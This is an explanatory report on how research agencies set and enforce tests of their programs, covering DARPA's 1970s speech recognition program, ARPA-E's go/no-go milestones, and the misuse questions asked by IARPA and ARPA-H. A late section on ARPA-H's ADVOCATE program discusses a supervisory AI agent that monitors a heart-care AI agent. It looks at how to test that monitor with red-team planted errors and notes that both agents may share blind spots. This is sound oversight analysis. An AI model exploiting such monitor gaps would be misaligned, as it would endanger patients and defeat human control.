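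Harpy made half the permitted errors with about a tenth of the permitted computing. The two Carnegie Mellon systems had the same task and test data, so their scores are comparable. The other systems' scores are much harder to compare because each team had its own subject, grammar, speakers and recording conditions.

### Why 1,000 words overstates the difficulty

A vocabulary of 1,000 words suggests that the computer had to pick the right word out of 1,000 every time. In fact the grammar ruled out nearly all of them. The Carnegie Mellon task was asking for documents from a collection, in questions such as "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" After "are Hugh", the only word the grammar allowed was the surname "Nagel". Across the whole grammar, the average was 33 words by the count in the table. (Erman and colleagues also gave averages of 10 and 40, depending on how they counted.)

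Hearsay-II's test sentences were about seven words long. If any of 1,000 words could fill each place, there would be 1,000⁷, or 10²¹, possible sentences. With 33 choices for each place, there are 33⁷, or about 43 billion, which is some 23 billion times fewer.

An invented figure shows what this does to accuracy. Suppose that any given wrong word has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching the sound better than the right word. Without a grammar, the system has to reject 999 wrong words in each of seven places, and it gets the whole sentence right with a probability of 0.999⁶⁹⁹³, about 0.1 percent. With 33 choices it rejects only 32 wrong words in each place, and the probability is 0.999²²⁴, about 80 percent. With HWIM's 196 choices it is about 26 percent. The system is equally good at hearing in all three cases. (The calculation is crude, since it treats every comparison as independent and assumes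 that the system already knows the preceding words.)

Hearsay-II's results also suggest that grammar mattered more than vocabulary size. In one experiment it misunderstood 7 of 34 sentences with a 250-word vocabulary and a loose grammar, but 4 of 34 with all 1,011 words and a tight grammar. The difference is only three sentences, but the larger vocabulary would be expected to cause more errors, not fewer. Grammar does not explain everything, though, since SDC's system had fewer choices per word than HWIM and still did worse.

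The restricted language also made Harpy's design possible. All the permitted sentences fitted into one network that the computer could search quickly, so Harpy could keep considering doubtful paths for longer. Hearsay-II had to discard possibilities earlier and sometimes discarded the right one. Erman and colleagues also credited Harpy's better rules for the sounds between words and its more thorough debugging. Tests on Harpy used few resources and its structure had settled earlier, whereas Hearsay-II's builders assembled their final version only in August 1976.

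### Whether anyone passed

Newell said that both Carnegie Mellon systems, Hearsay-II and Harpy, met the specifications and that no others did. Hearsay-II's own builders wrote that it came close, and that only Harpy clearly met and exceeded the targets. Their version seems right. Hearsay-II's error rate of 9 percent on 22 sentences means two mistakes, and a third would have put it over the limit. It was also tested on only one man's voice, while the specifications called for many speakers.

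Harpy's result is stronger, at roughly nine mistakes in 184 sentences. Its test was in one way harder than required, because the team recorded the speech in a computer terminal room instead of a quiet one. But Harpy had 20 training sentences from each speaker, while HWIM and SDC's system used none. Readers of the list could disagree about whether that was "slight" tuning and whether five people were "many". Tuning did help. When Reddy's team tested Harpy on spoken digits, errors rose from 2 percent to 7 percent when it used the same sound templates for everyone.

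According to the National Research Council, DARPA and the researchers had not worked out all the details of the tests at the start, and some people, including managers at DARPA, concluded that the program had failed. Roland likewise wrote that the agency cut speech funding because the work missed its benchmarks. Harpy, however, met the 1971 targets as written, which explicitly allowed an artificial grammar and set no minimum number of choices. The critics may have meant the program as a whole, in which most of the systems did fail, or they may have expected a machine that people could talk to more freely, which the targets did not require.

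### Why the money stopped

The steering committee proposed five more years of work, and DARPA had budgeted money for it. Newell, who warned that his memory of this was dim, recalled that a congressional staffer named Batista had killed a separate DARPA program on software technology. He said Heilmeier revived that program with perhaps half to three quarters of the speech money, which made the rest easy to take. Newell also believed Heilmeier had considered the speech program a boondoggle from the beginning.

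Licklider said the program had met its main objectives, but that this "wasn't enough to save it" because it had not produced a conspicuously good device to show people. By passing the test, Harpy had shown that a computer could answer spoken questions about a document collection from a few people who kept to its grammar. Newell's group had not included a military user in its targets, so this result could not meet Heilmeier's demand for a clear military use.

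Speech scientists were not inclined to defend the program either. They had been living on much smaller grants and thought DARPA should have spent the money on the science of speech instead of on large systems. After the program ended, even the competing teams complained that they would have done better if left alone. Newell disagreed. He thought the contest had kept everyone working on the problem, and called it a kind of forced science that succeeded. But the same arrangement failed when DARPA tried it for research on automatic programming. Newell thought this was because those researchers already had projects of their own and treated the new program as a way to pay for them, while most speech researchers had no other way to do the work they wanted.

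In the proceedings *Voice Technology for Interactive Real-Time Command/Control Systems Application* (edited by Breaux, Curran and Huff, 1977), Curran estimated that total government and industry spending on voice systems was growing despite the end of DARPA's program, though it was moving from basic research toward products. At Carnegie Mellon, Raj Reddy kept his group going with small sums from other sponsors, but BBN's speech project stopped.

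DARPA returned to speech on a large scale in 1984. This time its managers and the researchers agreed on the evaluation methods beforehand, and the systems were tested every year on common material. Good techniques spread quickly as a result, though the National Research Council noted that the shared tests may also have narrowed the range of approaches. By the end of that effort, in the early 1990s, working systems could recognize 10,000 words, spoken continuously by any speaker, roughly what Roberts had wanted in 1971.

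### What lasted

Other researchers went on to use Hearsay-II's blackboard to interpret images and sensor data, and it became a common feature of expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's reasoning. Harpy's beam search also remained in use. Harpy's single compiled network was harder to extend, because it grew rapidly with the complexity of the language and new kinds of knowledge were awkward to fit in. Reddy acknowledged in 1977 that the design did not extend easily to vocabularies of more than 10,000 words, but he thought storing the network on disk would help.

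Dragon, which did not take the final exam, used the approach that scaled best. James Baker described it in *Stochastic Modeling as a Means of Automatic Speech Recognition* (1975). Dragon treated speech as a chain of hidden states with a probability for each step from one to the next, which is now called a hidden Markov model. It got about half of its sentences wrong over a range of tasks and was several times slower than Hearsay-I, so it would very probably have failed in 1976. Lowerre kept Dragon's idea of a single network for Harpy but left out the transition probabilities. In the 1980s, speech researchers built their systems around statistical models of this kind, which could learn from recorded speech. Baker and his wife Janet, who had worked on the problem with him at Carnegie Mellon, founded Dragon Systems in 1982, and in 1997 the company released a dictation program with a 23,000-word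 vocabulary.

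## ARPA-E: milestones and the power to end projects

Harpy met its targets in 1976, but no rule made DARPA's funding for speech research depend on the result. Congress linked funding more closely to test results when it created a similar agency for energy, the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E). ARPA-E is part of the US Department of Energy, but its director reports directly to the secretary. Congress authorized it in 2007 and first funded it in 2009. It pays for energy technologies that companies consider too uncertain to develop alone.

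### The law and the agreements

ARPA-E's statute, *42 U.S.C. § 16538*, makes the agency's director responsible for "assessing the success of programs through the establishment of technical milestones". The director must also terminate programs that are not achieving their goals. Program directors, the equivalent of DARPA's program managers, serve renewable terms of up to three years. They set a program's goals, monitor its projects and recommend restructuring or ending those that go badly.

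The statute does not say that a project must end if it misses a milestone. That link comes from the conference report, in which House and Senate negotiators explained the 2007 act. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), the conference report told the director to set milestones and to "terminate or restructure" projects that missed them as fast as the agency had started them. This wording gives the director wide discretion, because a project that misses a milestone can be changed instead of ended.

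The agreements with performers are more exact. Most are cooperative agreements, under which the agency takes a substantial part in the work and may step in at any time. Each project has "go/no-go" milestones, usually starting early in its second year, which serve as the project's midterm exams. After each milestone, ARPA-E may continue the project, redirect it, pause it until more data arrive, or end it.

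Program directors and performers set the milestones by working backward from the final result. Performers tend to offer milestones they are sure of reaching, so the agency pushes them "to the edge, but not over". A milestone has to be specific and quantifiable, but the two sides can renegotiate it if they still see a clear path to the final objective. ARPA-E sets aside a project's whole budget at the start and pays the bills as they come in. A team that meets its milestones therefore doesn't need to worry about next year's appropriation, and the agency keeps whatever is left if it stops a project early.

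### Pitching a program

At the time of the National Academies' study, almost every new program began as an idea a candidate pitched in a job interview. Once hired, the program director spends months finding out who already works on the problem and where they are stuck. One early director spent six months talking to people who worked on power grids. Directors also try their ideas on colleagues elsewhere in the Energy Department, and one took blank stares or the reply "that will never work" as a good sign. This is a thorough way to answer Heilmeier's second question, about current practice and its limits.

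The director then holds a workshop with researchers and companies, partly to find performance targets that experts consider aggressive but reachable. To go further, the director must answer a set list of questions and defend the idea before all the other program directors. The staff call this "constructive confrontation", a phrase from the chip maker Intel. Several former directors told the National Academies that the worst thing that could happen to a new idea was for nobody to challenge it. The head of the agency makes the final decision.

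*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) reports that the process can take up to 18 months of a director's 36-month term, so most directors create only one program. They often leave before it ends. About 70 percent of projects had at least one change of program director, so the person who set a project's milestones was often not the one who judged whether it had met them. The National Academies found no sign that this harmed the projects. Those that changed directors were no more likely to end early or to finish with a bad rating.

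Applicants answer similar questions. Reviewers score a full application on its impact, technical merit, team and management plan. The applicant has to describe the state of the art and the improvement over it, define the outcomes, justify the approach with early data or sound principles, and supply a budget and a schedule with milestones. The application must also name the main technical risks and, as Heilmeier had wanted, give a strategy for reducing them. Applicants must also explain why nobody else will pay for the work, a requirement with no counterpart in Heilmeier's list.

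### Choosing projects that divide the reviewers

Only about 5 percent of applicants get through both stages, a short concept paper and a full application. Reviewers' scores have little to do with which applicants are selected. Selected applications averaged 3.7 out of 5 and rejected ones 3.3. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney, who analyzed ARPA-E's internal data as consultants to the National Academies, found that 49 percent of the projects the agency chose would not have been funded if it had simply funded the highest-scoring applications until the money ran out.

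Between two applications with the same average score, program directors were more likely to pick the one whose reviewers disagreed more. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, also found that they preferred proposals that reviewers described as creative. A proposal that one expert loves and another thinks impossible is a reasonable bet for an agency that wants a few large successes. Projects with low scores did not seem to do worse than the others, but by 2017 too few had finished for a regression analysis.

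A director who picks risky projects needs to be able to end the bad ones. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that ARPA-E's practices complement each other, and that letting one person choose risky projects may give poor results unless someone also manages them closely afterwards.

### SWITCHES: ten cents per ampere

The National Academies closely studied several programs, including SWITCHES, which began its projects in 2014 and focused on power transistors. These transistors switch large currents on and off in motor drives, electric cars and the equipment that connects solar panels to the grid. Nearly all of them were made of silicon, which becomes increasingly inefficient above 400 to 500 volts. Gallium nitride, silicon carbide and diamond can handle higher voltages and temperatures. They are wide-bandgap semiconductors, in which electrons need more energy before they can carry a current. Manufacturers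 knew about their advantages but stayed with silicon, which was cheap and had established suppliers.

The main target was a transistor rated for 1,200 volts and 100 amperes that cost less than 10 cents per ampere, or under $10 for the whole device. ARPA-E based this on what an electronics distributor was charging for silicon transistors, so its answer to "How is it done today?" was more or less a price list. According to the National Academies, the program had four main tasks:

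- making a crack-free base, or substrate, by a method that could become economical
- growing a semiconductor layer on it with the right electrical properties
- building working devices for higher and higher voltages
- writing a plan for getting them to market

ARPA-E divided about $29 million among 14 projects. Eleven used gallium nitride, two used diamond and one used silicon carbide. About half worked on the transistors and half on the materials underneath. The program director, Tim Heidel, and his staff were in contact with each team at least ten times a year. They canceled two projects within two years, which the committee took as evidence of active oversight.

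The voltage part of the target is easier to test than the price. Anyone with the right equipment can put 1,200 volts across a transistor and see whether it fails. The price depends on mass production, which no three-year research project will reach. Until a factory exists, the figure of 10 cents is an estimate based on assumptions about yields and volumes, and the performers know more about those than the examiner does.

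The committee expected a successful team to have a promising technology after three years and then to need another two to five years of funding to turn it into a product. It also noted that most of the large manufacturers of power electronics were not taking part, so no one was an obvious choice to take over the work. A SWITCHES project could therefore pass every electrical test without bringing anyone closer to replacing silicon, the reason the program mattered.

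Price targets can still be useful outside the program that sets them. GRIDS, an earlier ARPA-E program, funded ideas for storing electricity only if the applicant could project a cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour. Azoulay and colleagues report that this figure became the industry's usual benchmark.

### Red, yellow and green quarters

Every three months, performers report on their progress and the program director gives each project a color. Green means that it is meeting its milestones, yellow that it has missed some but can recover, and red that it has missed a go/no-go milestone and may not recover. In the data that Goldstein and Kearney analyzed, 55 percent of quarterly ratings were green, 38 percent yellow and 7 percent red. This is how ratings changed from one quarter to the next:

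| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

About a third of red ratings had improved by the following quarter, and some projects with several red quarters in a row recovered and ran to full term. The agency has no rule that automatically ends a project after, for example, two red ratings. The National Academies thought this sensible, since a team may fall behind when its lead researcher is ill.

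The milestones can also change during a project. When a team misses one, the program director tries to find out why, and may then lower the target, move the date or drop the milestone. If a team has met its milestones easily, the director may make the later ones harder. At least 45 percent of projects had a milestone added or deleted, and 17 percent had this happen in at least 25 percent of the quarters measured. Changes were probably more common than these figures show, because the agency's database often did not record changes to the wording or date of an existing milestone.

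The speech program kept the same targets for five years, and at the end people argued about what "many" speakers meant. ARPA-E avoids most such arguments by talking to its performers constantly. But its directors can also adjust an exam to fit the results, which setting the exam in advance was meant to prevent.

### How often ARPA-E stops

In *Know when to fold 'em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) studied how the agency uses these powers. They treated each project as a set of "real options", a finance term for choices that a manager may make later. The options are to abandon the project, or to shrink or expand its budget or timeline.

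They found that staff changed projects often, and changed timelines more than budgets. In an earlier round of their analysis, which the National Academies published, the average project began with $2.3 million and gained about $200,000 and half a year. Of the 440 projects in that analysis, ARPA-E ended 25 early. Both budgets and timelines were more likely to grow than to shrink, as Azoulay and colleagues also reported, so staff typically used active management to give a team more time.

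Twenty-five out of 440 is about 6 percent, but that understates how often projects end early, because many of the 440 were probably still running. According to its website, ARPA-E had funded 484 projects by August 2016. Of these, 249 were active, 210 had finished and 25 had been canceled. The committee divided 25 by 484 and got 5 percent. Of the 235 projects that were over, about 11 percent had been canceled. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because canceled projects end sooner than those that run their full course. The true rate was likely between 5 and 11 percent.

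Either way, the share is low for an agency that looks for long shots. In 2014, when 18 of 362 projects had ended early, Physics Today's *ARPA-E, a success by some measures, remains fragile* remarked on how few failures there had been. But these counts leave out projects that fail by running to completion, spending their budgets and producing little that anyone uses.

Goldstein and Kearney found that staff were more likely to change a struggling team's project than to reward a team that was doing well. They concluded that this kind of management reduces risk across a portfolio. The agency can accept doubtful projects at the start because it can limit its losses on them.

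They also found that projects whose budget or timeline the agency had cut were less likely to produce short-term research outputs than other projects that ended up about the same size. Comparing projects of similar size matters because smaller projects would be expected to produce less anyway. The result could mean that the directors cut the right projects, or that the cuts themselves did the damage, for example by making good people leave or by stopping an experiment shortly before it worked. The data cannot separate these explanations, because nobody knows what the canceled projects would have produced and the agency did not cut projects at random.

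The ratings have a similar problem. The program director who recommends ending a project also chooses its color, and might well mark it red after deciding to end it. All but three of the terminated projects were red in their last quarter, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that terminations follow the test. The National Academies could not tell whether changing milestones led to better ratings, because the agency had not systematically recorded why it changed them and there was no control group.

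The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. In 2018, Azoulay and colleagues described Goldstein and Kearney's work as the only quantitative analysis of internal program data from any ARPA agency. Goldstein and Kearney were coauthors of that 2018 paper, along with Azoulay and Fuchs. Azoulay and Fuchs had also sat on the National Academies committee, and Goldstein and Kearney were its consultants. The three accounts agree, but they draw largely on the same records.

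### What a midterm exam is worth

A hypothetical project illustrates the value of being able to stop. The first stage costs 10 and the second 40. The project has a 10 percent chance of success, and success is worth 400. Without an exam, the funder pays 50 for an expected benefit of 40, so the project has an expected value of −10 and the funder should turn it down.

Suppose there is a midterm exam between the stages, and the funder pays for the second stage only if the project passes. A good exam passes 90 percent of the projects that would succeed and 20 percent of those that would fail. A weak exam passes 60 percent of the projects that would succeed and 50 percent of those that would fail.

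| | No exam | Good exam | Weak exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching stage two | 100% | 27% | 51% |
| Expected cost | 50 | 20.8 | 30.4 |
| Expected benefit | 40 | 36 | 24 |
| Value | −10 | 15.2 | −6.4 |

With the good exam, 9 percent of projects pass and would succeed (0.1 × 0.9), and 18 percent pass but would fail (0.9 × 0.2), so the funder pays for the second stage only 27 percent of the time. Stopping a few projects that would have succeeded loses an average of 4 per project started, but the exam saves 29.2 in costs, which turns a bad investment into a good one. The weak exam also saves money, but it stops so many projects that would have succeeded that the project is still not worth starting.

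A short formula shows why. Let *s* be the share of would-be successes that pass, and *f* the share of would-be failures that pass. A success that passes brings in 400 and costs another 40, a gain of 360, and there is a 10 percent chance of having one. That contributes 36*s*. A failure that passes wastes 40, and the chance of having one is 90 percent, which takes away 36*f*. After subtracting the 10 for the first stage, the value is

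36 × (*s* − *f*) − 10.

With these numbers, the value depends only on the gap between the two pass rates. (The two 36s match by coincidence. For a project with a 5 percent chance of success, the formula would be 18*s* − 38*f* − 10, so letting failures through would do more harm.) The project is worth starting only if the gap is at least 28 percentage points. If the midterm exam can't distinguish projects that will succeed from projects that won't, the gap is zero and the value is −10, however strict the exam is.

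The formula also measures the loss from leniency. Suppose the funder uses the good exam but lets half of the projects that fail it, chosen at random, continue. The pass rates rise to 95 and 60 percent, the gap falls from 70 points to 35, and the value drops from 15.2 to 2.6. Overruling the exam can be worthwhile if the program director knows something that the exam missed, but in this example a project that would succeed must be more than eight times as likely to get a reprieve as one that would fail.

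ARPA-E gives reprieves often. If all its projects were like the invented one, ending only a tenth of them would give a value of −6, even if every terminated project were a true failure (*s* would be 100 percent and *f* about 89 percent). Stopping projects therefore can't by itself account for much of whatever success the agency has had. The low rate of early endings doesn't prove that ARPA-E is too lenient, because its actual projects may have much better odds or larger payoffs, and redirecting a project can rescue value that the example ignores. The calculation also assumes that researchers work the same way whether or not they face an exam, which models of incentives give reason to doubt.

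### The agency's own exam

Congress also required the energy secretary to offer the National Academy of Sciences a contract to evaluate ARPA-E itself after six years of operation, according to the U.S. Code section *Advanced Research Projects Agency—Energy* (2017). The evaluators had to recommend whether to continue the agency or close it. Congress didn't specify a measure or a passing score, so the test was vaguer than the ones ARPA-E gives its performers.

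In their assessment, the National Academies found clear signs that the agency was progressing toward its goals and no signs that it was failing or on a path to failing. They also wrote that it could not be expected to have met those goals in so few years and with so small a budget. These findings are fairly weak evidence of success, since an agency that would eventually fail might have looked much the same in 2017.

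The electricity storage projects show how little evidence was available. By early 2016, the 63 projects had led to 115 papers, 22 patents and six new companies, and 20 of the projects had attracted further funding. Four companies had a product on the market by the end of 2015, though the committee was not sure that these were all the products ARPA-E had paid for. In most cases ARPA-E had helped an existing company demonstrate or improve something the company was already developing. The committee thought a completely new idea takes seven to ten years to mature, longer than ARPA-E had existed.

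Congress has since made the next evaluation of ARPA-E optional. Under the current law, the secretary of energy "is authorized" to commission one, and it "may" include a recommendation on whether to close the agency.

ARPA-E is still running in 2026, but Congress cut its funding for the fiscal year from $460 million to about $350 million, according to Almeida (2026), in *ARPA-E Survives Proposed 57% Cut but Loses $110M in Energy Research Funding*. The Trump administration had proposed $200 million. The law had authorized up to $761 million for 2025. In March, the Association of American Universities still promoted the agency's active management as one of its strengths in a brief, *ARPA-E* (2026).

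Elsewhere in the Energy Department, projects have ended for reasons that have little to do with milestones. In April 2026 the department told Congress that it had reviewed 2,271 projects and planned to keep or modify 1,951 of them, while more than 300 that it had already terminated would stay terminated. According to Boyea, Daly and colleagues in *What Exactly Does “Rescoping” Mean?*, some of the changes were meant to fit the administration's priorities, such as by cutting work on solar power. The totals cover the whole department and do not show how many ARPA-E projects, if any, they include.

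The department's standard awards often include a clause that lets the government end them for its own convenience, so a performer can lose its funding even after meeting every milestone. *When Ambition Meets Reality*, a Federation of American Scientists report on federal clean energy programs, calls this "an easy kill switch". Officials had kept the clause because of habit and caution, though some of their staff objected.

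## IARPA and ARPA-H: added questions about misuse and access

ARPA-E's milestones can show that a project is failing, but not that a successful project will cause harm. The original Heilmeier Catechism has much the same gap. "What are the risks?" could cover both failure and harm, but Heilmeier's request for a risk reduction plan suggests that he meant risks that might stop the program from working.

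Jason Matheny, who directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) from 2015 to 2018, thought this was a blind spot. IARPA pays outside researchers to work on problems for the 18 US intelligence agencies. It runs its programs as tournaments, in which several teams compete on the same metrics and the unsuccessful ones lose their funding. The technology that performs best in a tournament is also the one most worth stealing.

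### Matheny's questions

In Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future*, Matheny listed the questions that IARPA asked in addition to Heilmeier's. In slightly shortened form, they were:

- How long would a major rival country need to turn the technology into a weapon after learning about it? How long would a terrorist group need, with resources like those of al-Qaeda in the 2000s?
- If someone leaked, stole or copied the technology, "would we regret having developed it?" What advantage from being first would last?
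- How could foreign intelligence services misinterpret the program, and how could IARPA make that less likely?
- Can defenses come before the offensive capability, or alongside it?
- Can the design make the technology harder to steal, copy and mass-produce?
- What could a red team, a group that plays the enemy, do to help answer these questions, and whose opinion would the manager respect?

Matheny thought it prudent to assume at least a 10 percent chance that a given classified technology would be stolen. He said that people who work behind guards and locked doors overestimate how well they keep secrets. Suppose the country gains G if it keeps a technology to itself and loses L if someone steals it. With a 10 percent chance of theft, the program is worth having only if 0.9G > 0.1L, so the loss must be less than nine times the gain. With a 30 percent chance, the limit falls to about 2.3 times.

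Many military technologies would probably pass that test, but some biology might not. In The Cipher Brief's *Getting the Intelligence Edge with High Risk, High Payoff Research*, an interview from his time as director, Matheny described an experiment in which changing one gene made mousepox resistant to all existing vaccines and antivirals. He also pointed out that a pathogen, unlike a stolen warhead, makes copies of itself.

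The question about misinterpretation covers a harm that can occur even if nothing is stolen. A foreign government that hears about a program may assume it is a weapon and start building its own.

Matheny found that research agencies seldom ask anyone to imagine that a program has succeeded and then work out how to defeat it. Managers have little desire to see their own investment fail. The agencies already pay independent research centers to test whether a technology works. He thought these centers could also try to defeat it, but they usually aren't asked to.

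Unlike Heilmeier's exams, these questions have no pass mark. If a manager estimates that a rival would need four years to copy a technology, nobody can check the figure before the agency decides whether to fund the program. The answers can still lead the agency to change a design or stop a program at the start.

### "Technology Roulette"

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, printed Matheny's list at the end of *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He argued that the American military's pursuit of superior technology does not necessarily make the country safer. Superior weapons may deter attacks but not accidents, and other countries soon acquire the same technology and often spend less on safety. Danzig expected the United States to lose control of some of what it creates, and thought that keeping "humans in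 the loop" would offer little protection.

His best argument for asking about this at the proposal stage is the insecurity of computer systems. Once a country depends on a technology, he wrote, regaining control is extremely expensive and may be impossible. But he believed that nobody could reliably estimate the risks, so some answers to Matheny's questions look like guesswork.

*How DARPA Can Anticipate Downside Risk* (2023), from the Institute for Progress, another think tank, was more optimistic about estimates. It urged DARPA to put probabilities on theft and misuse, and to concentrate on short-term forecasts that could be scored while the forecasters were still in their jobs. DARPA could then use their record to judge how far to trust their longer-term forecasts. The paper also warned that program managers might play down the risks of programs they were championing. Scoring forecasts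 is a reasonable answer to Danzig for common events such as leaks, but it helps much less with rare catastrophes, because a forecaster with an excellent record on small events may have no record on large ones.

### ARPA-H's two questions

ARPA-H, the health research agency, started with a longer list than DARPA's. ARPA-H's *The hidden questions behind the Heilmeier Questions* (2023), a guide for program manager applicants, listed ten questions. The first also covered which health problem the program would solve, which is very close to the addition Vincent Sabio wanted.

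Question 9 asked how the program would deal with cost, accessibility and user experience "to ensure equitable access to all people". The guidance told candidates to say who would use the product, whether it would be affordable, and whether people could get to it easily. It also mentioned patients with poor vision or limited movement.

In Question 10, ARPA-H asked candidates "How might this program be misperceived or misused" and how the manager could prevent that. It told them to consider how the American public and other nations might see the program, whether its data could create privacy or security problems, and whether "bad actors" could exploit the results. It also wanted them to think about unintended consequences and built-in safety mechanisms.

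The Learning Agency credits Matheny with the wording of question 10, but that wording isn't in the list he gave Statecraft. When Lisa Margonelli of Issues in Science and Technology asked where the question came from, people pointed her to Danzig's report. So ARPA-H probably took the idea from Matheny and broadened it. His questions were mostly about foreign governments and terrorists, while a health agency also has to worry about patients who refuse a treatment because they misunderstand it.

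Margonelli thought question 10 was realistic but too concerned with danger and loss of control. She suggested reversing it to ask how people might use a program's results for something better than its creators had imagined. She described Tracy Dixon-Salazar, who earned a doctorate to study her daughter's rare epilepsy. Dixon-Salazar's analysis of her daughter's genes led to a drug that drastically reduced the seizures.

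### ADVOCATE: an AI agent for heart patients

In January 2026 ARPA-H invited proposals for an AI program called ADVOCATE. The call, *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), answers most of Heilmeier's questions, though not in his order.

The aim is an AI system that looks after people with chronic heart disease at home. A doctor would prescribe it to a patient with heart failure, for example, or one who has had a heart attack. The system would read the patient's medical records and data from wearable devices, answer questions at any hour, and call in a human when necessary. It would also adjust some prescriptions on its own. (ARPA-H's own description, a "patient-facing autonomous agentic AI system", would not pass the rule against jargon, but it was writing for specialists.)

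Patients depend on occasional clinic visits, and nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist. Effective treatments exist, but many patients' conditions are poorly managed. NJIT's *Agentic AI-EnableD CardioVascular CAre TransfOrmation (ADVOCATE) Proposers' Day Special Notice* puts preventable deaths at more than 200,000 a year, which is a strong answer to "Who cares?" ARPA-H thinks the ADVOCATE system is possible now because large language models can reason about a patient's condition, but it does not pay teams to build such a model from scratch.

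*ARPA-H to invest $62M to build agentic AI agent for heart care* (Hughes, 2026) reported a cost of $62 million, near the bottom of the $50 million to $150 million that ARPA-H gives as its usual range for a program.

The exams vary greatly in how directly they test the aim. One requires the system to find and analyze the relevant patient data in under 100 milliseconds. This is quick to test, but heart failure usually changes over days, so the speed matters more for a smooth conversation than for the patient's health. The program's second phase includes a much better test, in which health systems will use the remaining teams' agents in large studies and compare the results with usual care. The agents must also be designed for authorization by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which ARPA-H does not control.

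The most unusual part of the program is a second AI agent, a "supervisory agent" that continuously watches the first and can take control of it. Separate teams are to build it, and ARPA-H wants it to work for other diseases too. The program thus builds a safeguard into the design, as Matheny and Danzig recommended, and pays some teams specifically to make it work. But ARPA-H also told applicants that more autonomous systems were likely to have more impact, so the program encourages the autonomy that makes supervision necessary.

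An invented example shows why a trial of benefits is a poor test of the supervisor. Suppose 20 percent of patients under usual care return to the hospital within three months, and the AI system reduces this to 16 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, a trial needs this many patients in each group:

7.85 × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.16 × 0.84) ÷ 0.04² ≈ 1,444.

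Suppose the trial has 1,500 patients in each group, and the unsupervised system makes a life-threatening prescription error for one patient in 1,000. The chance of no such error among 1,500 patients is 0.999¹⁵⁰⁰, or 22 percent. If a supervisor catches nine errors in ten, the chance that none gets through is 86 percent. A trial with no serious errors is therefore weak evidence that the supervisor works. Yet among a million patients, the supervisor would reduce the expected number of these errors from 1,000 to 100.

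Examiners could get a better answer by having a red team plant errors and count how many the supervisor stops. The team would need errors that the supervisor's builders hadn't seen. If both agents rely on similar language models, they may also overlook the same mistakes, and this shared weakness would be hard to detect with errors invented by humans.

ADVOCATE addresses access and misuse even without separate questions about them. Its main purpose is to improve access to specialists, and patients could use the system by phone call or text message as well as through an app. But its reliance on wearable devices could leave out people who can't afford or use one, which is the sort of problem question 9 was for. To prevent misuse, applicants had to provide encryption, access controls and audit logs. These protections matter more than usual because an intruder who took over the system might be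 able to change people's medicines.

### Back to eight questions

ARPA-H kept the access question for a time after the change of administration in January 2025. Its *Program Manager Application*, a web page that mentions a hiring freeze ordered in July 2025, still had ten questions but no longer used the word "equitable". The agency's new guide, *The Hidden Questions Behind The Heilmeier Questions* (2026), issued in August, left out both added questions.

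| | 2023 guide | Web page, July 2025 or later | August 2026 guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Access | "equitable access to all people" | "considered to reach everyone" | no question |
| Misuse | "misperceived or misused" | "misperceived or misused" | no question |
| Risks to cover | to the program and from it | to the program and from it | to the program |

ARPA-H gave no reason. The new administration's opposition to equity programs could explain the changes to question 9, but not the loss of question 10, which had more to do with security. The agency also removed warnings about dual use, health inequities and civil rights from its guidance on risks. The remaining guidance covers technical failure, poor management and slow adoption. Candidates can expect more feedback during the application process, so someone may still ask them about misuse in person.

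Another explanation is that ARPA-H wanted shorter applications. The limit for a program concept was three pages on the web page and is one page in the 2026 guide. Candidates should spend 99 percent of that page on the first four questions. They say very little about risks at this stage and leave cost, duration and exams until later, so ARPA-H makes its first selection largely without knowing how a candidate would test the idea. The exams are now slightly stricter for candidates who advance, because the metrics must show that the program is overcoming the limits of current practice.

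ARPA-H has also changed whom it hires to answer the questions. *What is a Program Manager?* welcomed nurses, anthropologists and public health specialists, and asked for at least a bachelor's degree. The agency's April 2026 job description required an advanced degree in science or engineering and ruled out policy and epidemiology (ARPA-H, 2026). The new requirements exclude some of the people most likely to raise access unprompted.

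ARPA-H has continued to launch programs. Its director, Alicia Jackson, marked her first 100 days in January 2026, according to ARPA-H's *Vitals* (2026), so she took over in about October 2025. Renee Wegrzyn was an earlier director. Research!America's *ARPA-H Health Innovation Projects and Initiatives* (2026) lists three launches in the five weeks after January 13, including ADVOCATE and a program on the misfolded proteins involved in Alzheimer's disease. In September, HHS (2026), the health department that includes ARPA-H, announced SURPASS, an ARPA-H program to improve how clinical trials are designed and run.

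### Whether the list should grow

The main argument for adding questions is that agencies have different missions. The armed forces can decide who receives the technology DARPA develops, but a health agency has no such control, and a treatment that most patients can't afford or reach has largely failed. Russell Shilling, a former DARPA program officer who later advised an education research fund, made a similar case for schools. He found it useful to ask how a solution would scale across a broad range of students and what ethical risks it carried, including to privacy.

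Adam Russell, who helped set up ARPA-H, told The Learning Agency that agencies should welcome the freedom to add questions. But he thought an agency should stick to its list once it had chosen one, which he called being "catechommitted". John Garofolo, who was a program manager at IARPA alongside Matheny, later returned to the government's standards institute, NIST, where he added a question about what would happen if nobody pursued the idea.

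Other former DARPA managers cared less about the wording. Bob Douglass considered the mindset behind the questions much more important than the questions themselves. He treated the list as a first filter, after which an agency could consider law, ethics, safety and privacy. Joshua Elliott said that no list would ever cover every consideration, and that its purpose was to make people think and keep revising. Neither opposed additions outright, but their view weakens the case for a longer list, because a good reviewer can bring up misuse without a tenth question if the questions are only meant to start a conversation.

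People may treat a longer list as merely a form to fill in. The University of Rochester's *ARPA-H Heilmeier Catechism* looks like one, with ten questions and a blank space under each. In a three-page concept, ten answers get less than a third of a page each on average. The guidance for questions 9 and 10 contained eight further questions apiece, and nobody could answer them all properly in that space, so most candidates would probably have written a few reassuring sentences.

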